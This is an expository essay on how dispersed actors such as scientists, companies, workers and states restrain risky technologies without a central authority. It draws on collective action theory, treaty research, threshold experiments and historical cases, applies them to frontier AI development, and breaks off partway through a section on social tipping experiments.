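# When dispersed actors restrain a risky technology without a central authority

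## Who holds diffuse power, and what coordination means

Some technologies that promised large gains have stayed unbuilt, arrived late or gone out of production, although nobody could order everyone involved to hold back. The world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org. *Paths Untaken*, by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas (2022), reports that states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Scattering particles in the upper atmosphere might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in damage from global warming for about a thousandth of that amount, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts. Yet the actors with most to gain have not pursued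 the idea. The same puzzle now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because rival companies in more than one country build these models and no body can tell all of them to slow down.

Power over a technology is diffuse when many actors influence it and none can command the rest. A central authority is a single body that can command every actor whose restraint matters. A national government is a central authority for a problem confined within its borders, but even a strong government is one actor among many when the problem crosses them.

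Restraint means forgoing, delaying or limiting an activity that would benefit the one who forgoes it. A firm that drops a product nobody would buy is not showing restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition that covers only actors who could have expected to profit and who held back out of concern for harm to others. The wider definition also includes a company that holds back because it fears a lawsuit. Both definitions require that the actor stood to benefit, which can be hard to establish. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear how much of that value Pfizer or Moderna could have captured, so the companies may have given up very little.

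In a collective action problem, everyone gains if everyone acts, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of two industrial nations that tax each other's exports. Both would be better off if both removed these barriers, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. Actors who could restrain a risky technology are likewise tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint while exercising none themselves.

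Coordination, in the broad sense, means that dispersed actors bring their conduct into line without an order from above. Some coordination is easy. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, Robert de Neufville (2021) contrasts the development of common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly align, with competitive races, where they diverge. Holding back a profitable technology is usually more like a race.

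### What each actor can withhold

Developers depend on things that other people control, and those people have a lever to the extent that they can withhold them.

Scientists control credibility and, through their journals, publication. Policymakers and the public tend to defer to what they see as the official scientific view, so a field can nearly end a line of research by treating it as disreputable. Climate scientists and activist groups did this to research on artificially cooling the planet. Very few people may hold this power, though. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo.

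Companies decide what to make and whom to sell it to. In 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling facial recognition to police forces, and Amazon and then Microsoft soon did the same. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) caution that each company might have acted without the others, since the announcements came amid mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Microsoft's president did, however, acknowledge the other two firms' steps.

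Workers' power comes from their labour, and is greatest when they are hard to replace. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to classify drone video with AI, and management later announced that Google would leave the project. The same tactic failed at Amazon that year, when about 6,000 employees asked the company to stop using AI for oil extraction. Cihon and colleagues attributed much of the workers' influence to a shortage of AI talent, and expected it to fade if universities trained more people or demand for AI workers fell.

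Customers and investors control money. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke 2021) describes how large pharmaceutical companies, which buy a great deal of synthetic DNA, pressed its manufacturers to screen orders and buyers for signs of misuse. Shareholders have more formal power than customers because they can replace a company's board, but activist investors won only 76 board seats in 205 campaigns in 2019, by a count that Cihon and colleagues cite. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, so other investors cannot outvote them.

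Courts and local governments act on one defendant or one building site at a time. A court can make a producer pay for harm, which gives other producers a reason to be careful, and a town can refuse a permit. Even a mistaken belief about the law may restrain a technology. Maas notes that England went centuries without adopting mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

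States have the most powerful tools, law and trade, but can use them only within their reach. Italy banned nuclear power. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts. Neither country's choice bound France, where nuclear plants remained far more acceptable.

Law can still play a part when power is diffuse. States acted in all four of the historical cases that offer the fullest comparison with AI: recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), ozone-depleting chemicals, tobacco and greenhouse gases. After biologists recommended rules for their own experiments at the Asilomar meeting of 1975, the US National Institutes of Health made those rules a condition of funding. Governments wrote treaties on the other three. National and international measures also reinforced one another. *The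 WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that when Uruguay had to defend a tobacco control measure before a legal tribunal, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was crucial to its defence. The cases differ in how many independent authorities had to converge.

### Words, conduct and persistence

People often use "coordination" for three different achievements without distinguishing them: agreeing in words, changing conduct, and maintaining the change when it goes against the actor's interests. Each case is judged by all three, whether the actors are biologists in the 1970s or AI companies today, because an actor can achieve one without achieving the next.

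Companies' conduct can sometimes be measured against their promises. In 2023 a group of technology companies made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their publicly known behaviour against those commitments, and the scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60%. Many of the commitments were vague, and no mechanism existed to monitor them or inform the public, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as well as a lack of action.

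Conduct is hard to judge because an actor can keep a promise that required nothing new. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little enforcement. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75%, finds that it makes no more mistakes in concert than one in a better-funded district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom put much effort into negotiating ones they expect to break. A better measure is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty moves its members away from the course they would have taken without it. Researchers can't observe that course directly,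 so they have to estimate it from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend, and Downs and colleagues concede that either estimate is crude.

Much broader evidence supports their suspicion. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects. Only treaties on trade and finance showed measurable progress towards their aims. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record and was associated with increases in child labour, among other effects, possibly because repressive governments gain diplomatic credit for signing and face few consequences afterwards. But negotiating may itself change how governments behave, since the review found larger effects around the time of signing than at ratification or entry into force.

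Persistence is the most demanding test, and easy agreements provide little evidence of it. If a treaty requires almost no sacrifice from its members, they have almost nothing to gain by cheating, so a long record of compliance is unsurprising. Deeper agreements give members more reason to cheat, and Downs and colleagues saw very little evidence that states could sustain them without better enforcement.

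*Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* sets out a related scheme that scholars of environmental governance use to distinguish output (rules issued, meetings held), outcome (changed behaviour) and impact (change in the problem itself). Output and outcome correspond roughly to words and conduct. Impact differs from persistence because a group can maintain its restraint for decades while outsiders undo all the good it does.

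### How much a handful of cases can prove

The four historical cases are a small sample, and scholars return to them partly because they are famous. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* calls the ozone regime a rare success in international environmental politics and puts the climate regime near the other end of the scale, so anyone who reasoned from ozone alone would expect far too much of treaties. The problems also differed in kind. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some analysts describe ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that the interests of those involved lay close together. Even a mediocre treaty might have solved such a problem. Comparing the cases can suggest which conditions mattered but cannot isolate any of them, because the cases differ in many ways at once and there are more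 candidate explanations than cases.

Famous cases can also make restraint look rarer than it is. Maas argues that people remember new weapons and failed arms control, but tend to forget technologies that nobody built or assume they would never have worked. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. The causes vary widely. Electric cars lost ground in the United States after the 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, and bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles. The list is therefore evidence against the belief that every useful technology gets built on schedule, but weaker evidence that people can hold one back on purpose.

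Loke asked a narrower question and got a much smaller number. The study looked for self-governance, in which private actors coordinate on matters not obviously related to profit, with minimal involvement from governments. Loke collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and rated them for private leadership, harm to third parties and a focus on technology. Seven seemed somewhat similar to AI development, and one of those dropped out for lack of information. The remaining six, with the dates that Loke gave in a forum post asking for further examples, are:

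- the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues, who tried to keep nuclear research from Germany (1939–1940)
- the Asilomar conference (1975)
- biology journals that discussed limits on publishing dangerous research (2001–2011)
- DNA synthesis companies that screened orders and buyers (2004–2012)
- nanotechnology companies in the United States, Britain and Europe (2004–2007)
- two synthetic biology conferences (2006).

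Loke judged the first two the most successful and concluded that self-governance of technology risk has been rare. This is partly because few powerful technologies have both civilian and military uses, and governments developed many of those that do.

Five factors seemed to help. One was a visible danger. The physicists faced one in the war with Germany, while the nanotechnology companies had nothing comparable and failed. Another was the threat of clumsy regulation if the field did nothing, which was a large motive at Asilomar but apparently not for Szilard. Small numbers also made agreement easier, since Szilard could approach many of the influential physicists in person and four firms held 80% of the market for synthetic DNA. Gatekeepers such as journals and large customers could shut out those who refused, and the synthetic biologists, who lacked such support, failed. Finally, respected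 scientists had to publicly support the effort or make some of the sacrifices themselves. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a new result on carbon, which was one turning point in the nuclear case.

Loke describes the work as the unpolished product of a summer fellowship and its ratings as highly subjective. Four of the six cases come from biology. The factors are meant to explain why self-governance efforts occur, but the sample includes no field that faced a danger and did not attempt self-governance. The comparison is therefore better evidence about why some attempts succeeded than about why anyone made them.

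The study also found little support for the idea of purely private restraint, because governments usually wrote the rules down afterwards. They did not always make the rules stricter. For example, the US Department of Health and Human Services' document on screening DNA orders was weaker than both standards the companies had already written.

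## When restraint pays: free-riding, coalitions and penalties

Loke found that self-governance is rare and that it is easier when few actors have to agree. Collective action theory offers a reason for both findings and suggests what can make restraint worthwhile. Seven conditions help: accepted evidence of the danger, few pivotal actors, an affordable substitute, visible compliance, a penalty for refusing, compensation for losers, and a convener. An actor is pivotal if its refusal alone would defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint. A convener is a body, meeting or event that lets each actor expect the others to show restraint too.

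### Why large groups often fail to act

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if they are all rational and agree on both the goal and the method. Someone who works for a shared benefit bears the full burden of their effort but receives only a fraction of the result. Social scientists had previously taken it for granted that people would act on a common interest.

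According to Olson, one member of a group will provide a shared benefit alone if and only if that member's share of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by the total gain. If a measure costs 5 and is worth 50 to the whole group, anyone who receives more than a tenth of the gain will pay for it, and the others will benefit for free. In a group of a thousand equal members, each receives only a thousandth of the gain, so nobody pays.

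Larger groups find it harder to act for three reasons. Each member gets a smaller share of the gain, a few members are less likely to gain enough to cover the cost between them, and organising costs more. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay the whole cost alone, and "intermediate" if no member would do so but each would notice if another failed to contribute. In a "latent" group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone. Such a group will act only if its members face selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether the individual contributes. Olson thought that most labour unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

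Small groups with much at stake organise best, especially if some members have more at stake than others. A large landowner saves more from a property tax cut than a cottager does, so has more reason to lobby for it. The landowner also ends up bearing more than a fair share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Threatening to stop lobbying does little to make others contribute, because the landowner would lose the most by stopping.

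The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of group size*, objected that larger groups also have more resources and more potential contributors, and that when theory conflicts with empirical research, the theory is usually wrong. Her objection is strongest for campaigns, because a few hundred committed people can run one and a larger population is more likely to contain them. It is weaker for restraint, which may require almost everyone who could build or sell the technology to hold back.

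The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to regulation. If a rule spreads small benefits over millions of people and concentrates its costs on a few firms, the firms have a strong reason to oppose it and hardly any beneficiary has a reason to campaign for it. Wilson thought such rules could still pass if a skilled campaigner used a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees the same imbalance in preparations for AI failures. The benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on those who must slow development, narrow the uses of their models or pay for standby capacity.

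### A model with ten actors

In a simple model, each of *n* actors loses *c* by restraining itself, and each act of restraint gives every actor, including the one who restrains itself, a benefit *b*. If *b* is less than *c*, no actor gains overall by restraining itself alone. If *c* is less than *n* times *b*, everyone is better off when all restrain themselves than when nobody does. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) analyses treaties with a slightly more general version of this model.

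Suppose there are ten actors, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every actor, itself included, a benefit of 1. An actor that restrains itself alone has a net loss of 4. If all ten do so, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. The table shows one actor's payoff depending on what the other nine do. Its last column adds a penalty, explained below.

| Others who restrain themselves | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from holding out | Payoff from holding out, with penalty |
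|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 3.6 |

Without the penalty, an actor always gets 4 more by holding out than by showing restraint. Ten self-interested actors therefore end up with nothing, although each could have had 5. Better information would not help them, because everyone in this example already understands the situation.

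An alternative product removes the free-riding problem if it cuts the cost of restraint below 1, which is what each actor's own restraint is worth to that actor. At a cost of 0.8, a lone restrainer gains 0.2, so everyone switches without any agreement. Cutting the cost only from 5 to 2 leaves the temptation to free-ride in place.

Penalties on outsiders can turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each actor prefers restraint only if enough others restrain themselves. Suppose that every actor who joins an agreement reduces each outsider's payoff by 0.6, perhaps by refusing to trade. Once seven others have joined, an outsider loses 4.2 to penalties and keeps 2.8, but would get 3 by joining. With only six others in the agreement, staying out is still slightly better. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everybody does. Which one occurs depends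 on what the actors expect of one another.

Weak penalties may achieve nothing. In this example, a penalty below about 0.44 per member would leave holding out more attractive even when all nine others had joined, while a penalty of 1 would lower the participation threshold from seven others to five.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett describes treaties with trade sanctions in much the same way. Joining becomes attractive once a significant number of countries have joined, although members are still tempted to leave the work to others. The best-known example is the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with non-members. The model also leaves out the considerable cost to a country of giving up trade to impose the penalty. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack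 credibility and legitimacy.

### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

Countries have no outside authority to enforce their agreements, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett examined two models of such treaties and concluded that the treaties do little good when many countries share a resource.

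The ten-actor example shows why. Suppose there is no penalty and the members of an agreement jointly choose what is best for them as a group. Each member's restraint takes 5 from its own payoff and adds 1 to every actor's, including its own, so restraint benefits the group only if it has more than five members. Five members would break even, and we assume they would abandon restraint. With six members, each gains 1 and each of the four outsiders gains 6. The members would rather be outsiders, but the agreement is stable because a member who left would get nothing once the other five abandoned restraint, and an outsider who joined would reduce its own payoff from 6 to 2.

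Changing the cost of restraint changes the size of the stable coalition, and not in the way one might hope:

| Cost of restraint | Total gain if all ten restrain themselves | Size of the stable coalition | Total gain it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 3 | 24 |

Barrett proved for the general linear model that fewer countries join as the gains from cooperation grow. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with three countries or succeed with 200, but all the world's countries can sustain it only when the total gains are small. The table also shows that cheaper substitutes can backfire. Cutting the cost from 5 to 2 shrinks the coalition from six to three and reduces the total gain, because a smaller group now finds it worthwhile to carry on alone.

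Actors who deal with one another repeatedly can answer defection in kind, an idea Axelrod's work made famous. In theory, this reciprocity can sustain cooperation among any number of sufficiently patient players, but retaliation also hurts those who retaliate. If all ten actors restrain themselves and one then defects, the other nine still gain 4 each by continuing, and would gain nothing if they abandoned restraint to punish the defector. The defector can expect them to forgive, so the threat does not deter. But if one member leaves a coalition of six, the remaining five have nothing to lose by giving up, so their threat is believable.

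This reasoning bears on the dispute between Downs and colleagues, who thought deep agreements needed enforcement, and scholars who thought states mostly keep their promises anyway. Barrett assumed for the sake of argument that states always comply with treaties they have joined, and found that full cooperation was still limited to small numbers of states because no norm obliges a state to join. The hard part is getting states to participate. A cheating member can do no worse than behave like an outsider, so a penalty that deters states from staying out will generally deter cheating too.

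Barrett's analysis treats all countries as identical, though real countries differ, and it barely addresses partial cooperation. It also concerns states, and companies face different rules. Courts can enforce contracts between firms that are legally allowed to cooperate, but firms that are forbidden to cooperate may be unable even to negotiate openly.

Negotiators can partly remedy free-riding with a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have joined. Early joiners then don't risk restraining the technology alone. If the treaty among the ten actors required all ten to join, each would gain 5 by signing and 0 by refusing, so all would sign. But the clause has to be binding, because if one actor refused, the other nine would gain 4 each by dropping the requirement and going ahead, and the refuser would gain 9.

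Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation*, asked why countries would adopt minimum participation clauses when they know they will be tempted to free-ride. In their model, countries choose a binding minimum, but the resulting coalition still leaves some countries out. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost every international environmental treaty has such a clause, but researchers knew little about how well the clauses worked, so their popularity is weak evidence of their effect. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats them as a response to states' uncertainty about one another's willingness to cooperate, which Barrett's basic model leaves out.

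### When one holdout is enough

In the cases so far, every act of restraint has helped a little, whatever the others did. Climate change is roughly like this, because each tonne of emissions that a country avoids reduces the total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), pointed out that protection against other dangers depends on the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains a stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest point, however high the rest of the wall is. A technology that can cause a catastrophe as soon as anyone builds it is also a weakest-link danger.

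Free-riding is less tempting in such cases. Suppose that each of the ten actors gets 10 if all restrain themselves and nothing otherwise, with restraint again lowering an actor's payoff by 5. If the other nine hold back, the last one gains 5 by doing the same and nothing by refusing. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply a common good much less when the weakest link determines the outcome. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

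The same arrangement is fragile when actors differ. If restraint costs one of the ten 12 instead of 5, that actor will refuse and the others' restraint will be pointless, even though the ten would gain a total of 43 from success. The other nine would gain 45, so they could pay the holdout enough to change its mind, which is the case for compensating losers. But the prospect of compensation gives the holdout a reason to demand most of the 45, and gives others a reason to pose as holdouts. Olson noted that a single refuser has extraordinary bargaining power whenever an arrangement needs everyone. Raising the money is also a collective action problem, because each of the nine would prefer that the others paid.

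The right response to a refusal therefore depends on the kind of danger. If safety depends on total effort, nine actors can go ahead with restraint without the tenth and still gain 4 each, and it may be a mistake to delay to persuade it. If safety depends on the weakest link, restraint without the tenth achieves nothing, so persuading, paying or compelling that actor matters more than any further effort by the rest.

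Among commercial rivals, one holdout can defeat the others' restraint even when the danger depends on total effort. Olson contrasted lobbying groups, which welcome new members, with firms that agree to restrict output to raise prices. A firm outside such an agreement can expand and take the sales the others give up, until the agreement no longer benefits them. The agreement therefore usually needs every firm in the market, unless the outsider's costs rise steeply as it grows. Companies that hold back a risky product face a similar threat if a rival can serve their customers. The ten-actor model understates their difficulty because its outsiders take nothing from the members.

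### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Some dangers have a threshold beyond which damage suddenly becomes much worse. A threshold can help actors cooperate, because each may see that its own contribution could decide whether the group crosses it. Researchers have tested this in laboratory games played for money.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2008, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes and partly repeats. Groups of six people received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. The group needed €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player. If it fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing whatever they had kept, depending on the version of the game.

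A player who contributed a fair share in a successful group kept €20 for certain. A player who contributed nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 in the most dangerous version of the game, €20 in the middle one and €36 in the safest. Success clearly paid better than universal inaction only in the most dangerous version. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target, and most groups across all versions failed, although the players knew both the target and the danger.

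Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how precisely players knew the threshold. 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip contributed returned €0.05 to every member of the group, and everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell below the threshold. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a range centred on 150. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced non-binding pledges.

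Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would break down once the range was wider than about 15.8 chips. When a group is contributing enough to be safe, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05 return. Doing so raises the chance of losing €15 by one divided by the width of the range. With a range of 10 chips the added risk costs €1.50 on average, so it pays to contribute. With a range of 20 it costs only €0.75, so it pays to withhold the chip. The results followed the prediction closely:

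| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the second version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the last, only one group reduced its risk at all, and only by 7%. Students mostly used pledges to signal what they meant to give when the range was narrow, but when it was wide they mainly pledged to encourage others to contribute, and then often gave less themselves. The students were drawn from the same population throughout, so the gap between pledges and contributions came from the incentives.

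Earlier work, including a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that cooperation collapsed when people were uncertain where the threshold for damage lay, but was unaffected by uncertainty about how bad the damage would be. Mengesha applies these experiments to frontier AI, where developers disagree about which level of risk is unacceptable and cannot see how others would respond to a warning. That comparison is reasonable, but Mengesha also writes that uncertainty about the consequences makes cooperation collapse, which Barrett and Dannenberg's results do not support. In this kind of game, accepted evidence of danger can sustain restraint only if the actors also agree roughly where the danger begins.

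Two qualifications make the finding less bleak. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. And by Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, doubling the loss doubles the uncertainty that cooperation can survive. A severe enough danger could therefore justify restraint even if its threshold were poorly known. The students had only a few euros at stake and made their final contributions in a single round, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of how governments or companies would behave.

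### Commons that their users govern

Elinor Ostrom, in *Collective action and the evolution of social norms*, notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis" because it implies that no self-interested person in a large group will contribute without coercion or some other special device. But her field research on shared resources such as fisheries and pastures showed that users can often make their own rules and keep to them for long periods. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists four of the conditions Ostrom identified: small groups, clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher with repeated offences.

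These conditions are closer to Olson's theory than the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" suggest. Olson also expected more cooperation in small groups and in groups that could reward or punish individuals. Ostrom added evidence that users could create the necessary monitoring and penalties themselves. In terms of the ten-actor model, monitoring reveals who is holding out, penalties reduce the gain from holding out, and clear boundaries keep outsiders from taking what the members have saved.

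Barrett doubts that the lesson transfers easily to relations between states, because local users act in places where a government could intervene. Ostrom's study opens with the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, whose cooperative developed its own rules, but national legislation had already given such cooperatives jurisdiction over the matter.

Boundaries are even harder to reproduce on a global scale, although states have sometimes managed it. Iceland extended its claim to the surrounding fishing grounds from 12 to 50 miles in 1972 and to 200 miles in 1975. Other countries eventually recognised the claim, as Barrett recounts. Iceland could then keep foreign boats out and manage the stock better. In effect, this turned a problem among many states into one that a single government could handle. The method does not work for countries around a shared sea if the fish disperse evenly or the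 pollution mixes, because a boundary then cannot protect any country's share.

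## How one actor's restraint leads others to follow

A group can fail to adopt joint restraint even when every member would accept it, because each is unsure what the others believe and will do. In an assurance game, the payoffs alone do not move a group from no restraint to full restraint. One actor has to go first, or enough actors have to move together.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling used an example from ice hockey. After a stick injured the brain of the Boston Bruins player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* reported on why players still didn't wear helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league forced them all to. Green's team-mate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but then didn't.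 Yet according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a compulsory rule when they vote in secret.

The right remedy depends on why the players went without helmets. Some feared ridicule. That fear fades once everyone wears a helmet, so the league could probably repeal its rule after a few seasons and players would keep wearing them. Others thought a helmet would make them play worse. They would still see an advantage in taking theirs off while everyone else kept theirs on, so the league would have to keep enforcing the rule.

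Schelling drew the same distinction for either-or choices in general. Some better outcomes sustain themselves once people confidently expect them, and talking may be enough to bring them about. Others need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

### Thresholds and chain reactions

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how people join a collective action one after another. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on what others do, such as joining a strike.

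A hundred people stand in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

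Let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* is acting now, the share acting in the next period is *F(r)*, and the process stops when *F(r)* equals *r*.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100, with no change in the average threshold. Chance differences in who joins a crowd have a similar effect. Suppose that thresholds from 0% to 99% are equally common in a city and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half of the crowds will therefore produce one rioter or none.

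These results limit how well anyone can predict restraint. Two industries whose members hold nearly identical views may end up with opposite outcomes, and a survey of average opinion would not reveal the difference. Inferring members' views from the outcome is just as risky, because in an industry where nobody held back, many might have done so if one or two others had gone first.

The political scientist Michael Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, replied that bandwagon models of this kind overstate how fragile collective action is. In later work Chwe traced much of the sensitivity to an assumption that communication never runs both ways. In the altered crowd, two people with threshold 2 watch the window break and wait. If they could agree to act together, each would have two others acting, and the riot would spread to all 100.

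### Knowing what the others know

Talking helps only if people know that the others got the message. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to get off for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on, because neither knows whether the other heard. Even if one sees the other look up, the second may not know that the first saw. They need common knowledge of the invitation, which means that each knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on.

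Hardly anybody reasons through so many layers, and people who can see one another listening don't need to. Chwe interprets many public ceremonies as ways to make listeners visible to one another. In an inward-facing circle, for example, everyone can check that everyone else is paying attention. Chwe also found that most advertisements during the Super Bowl were for products that people want more when others buy them.

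How people's acquaintances overlap can matter more than how many people know one another. In an example from Chwe, worked through in University of Illinois lecture slides, four people will each revolt only if at least three of the four do. They stand in a square, and each knows the thresholds of the two neighbours but not of the person opposite. Each therefore knows of three willing people, including themselves, but nobody revolts because, as far as each can tell, the person opposite might refuse under any circumstances. A neighbour who knew of that refusal, and didn't know whether the other neighbour was willing, would stay at home. If three of the four all know one another's thresholds instead, those three revolt.

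For the same reason, a public statement can lead to restraint when private agreement cannot. Suppose that ten companies each tell a mediator in confidence that they would pause a risky project if the other nine did. The mediator now knows that a pause is possible, but the companies don't. If the mediator writes to each company separately, all ten learn that the others are willing, but none can be sure that the others received the letter. If the mediator reads out the answers with all ten in the room, each company also knows that the others heard them.

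People may also hide what they want. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which *Modelling social norms* defines as publicly expressing preferences that conflict with one's private ones. It can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that few others share their view. A scientist who privately favours limits on a line of research may praise it in public to protect a career, and colleagues with the same doubts then take the praise as a sign that they are alone. A public objection makes the next one safer, so apparent unanimity can collapse quickly. A secret ballot with a published total can also reveal a hidden majority without identifying its members.

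Actors who want restraint, and know that the others want it too, may still be unsure which restraint to adopt. A focal point is an option that stands out, so that each expects the others to choose it. In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling recalled that he and two friends had considered where to meet if they got separated in a city, and all three thought of the main post office. A complete halt on a named date stands out in the same way, but "proceed more carefully" does not, because each actor has to guess how the others will interpret it.

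### How large a committed minority has to be

A few actors who commit regardless of what others do may start the chain reaction. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many committed people this takes in a simple game. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept pushing a different one.

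In five groups, the confederates made up no more than 21% of the population, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name in every group. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

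Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their model, the share of people needed to tip a group rises with the number of past rounds that people remember. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from other work ranging from 3.5% to 40%.

The experiment is also weak evidence about costly restraint, because players had no reason to prefer one name to another and earned more by switching once enough partners had switched. The confederates also did not depend on the money their choices earned. A company that gives up a profitable product keeps losing that profit no matter how many rivals do the same, and the last firm still selling may earn more than before. In the ten-actor model without a penalty, even nine committed actors would not lead the tenth to show restraint.

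In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of 20 people, who repeatedly met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. The players' preferences then flipped one by one until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched to green. Players who failed to match their partners paid a penalty, which was heaviest for those who chose an unpopular colour, so it was expensive to be among the first to switch.

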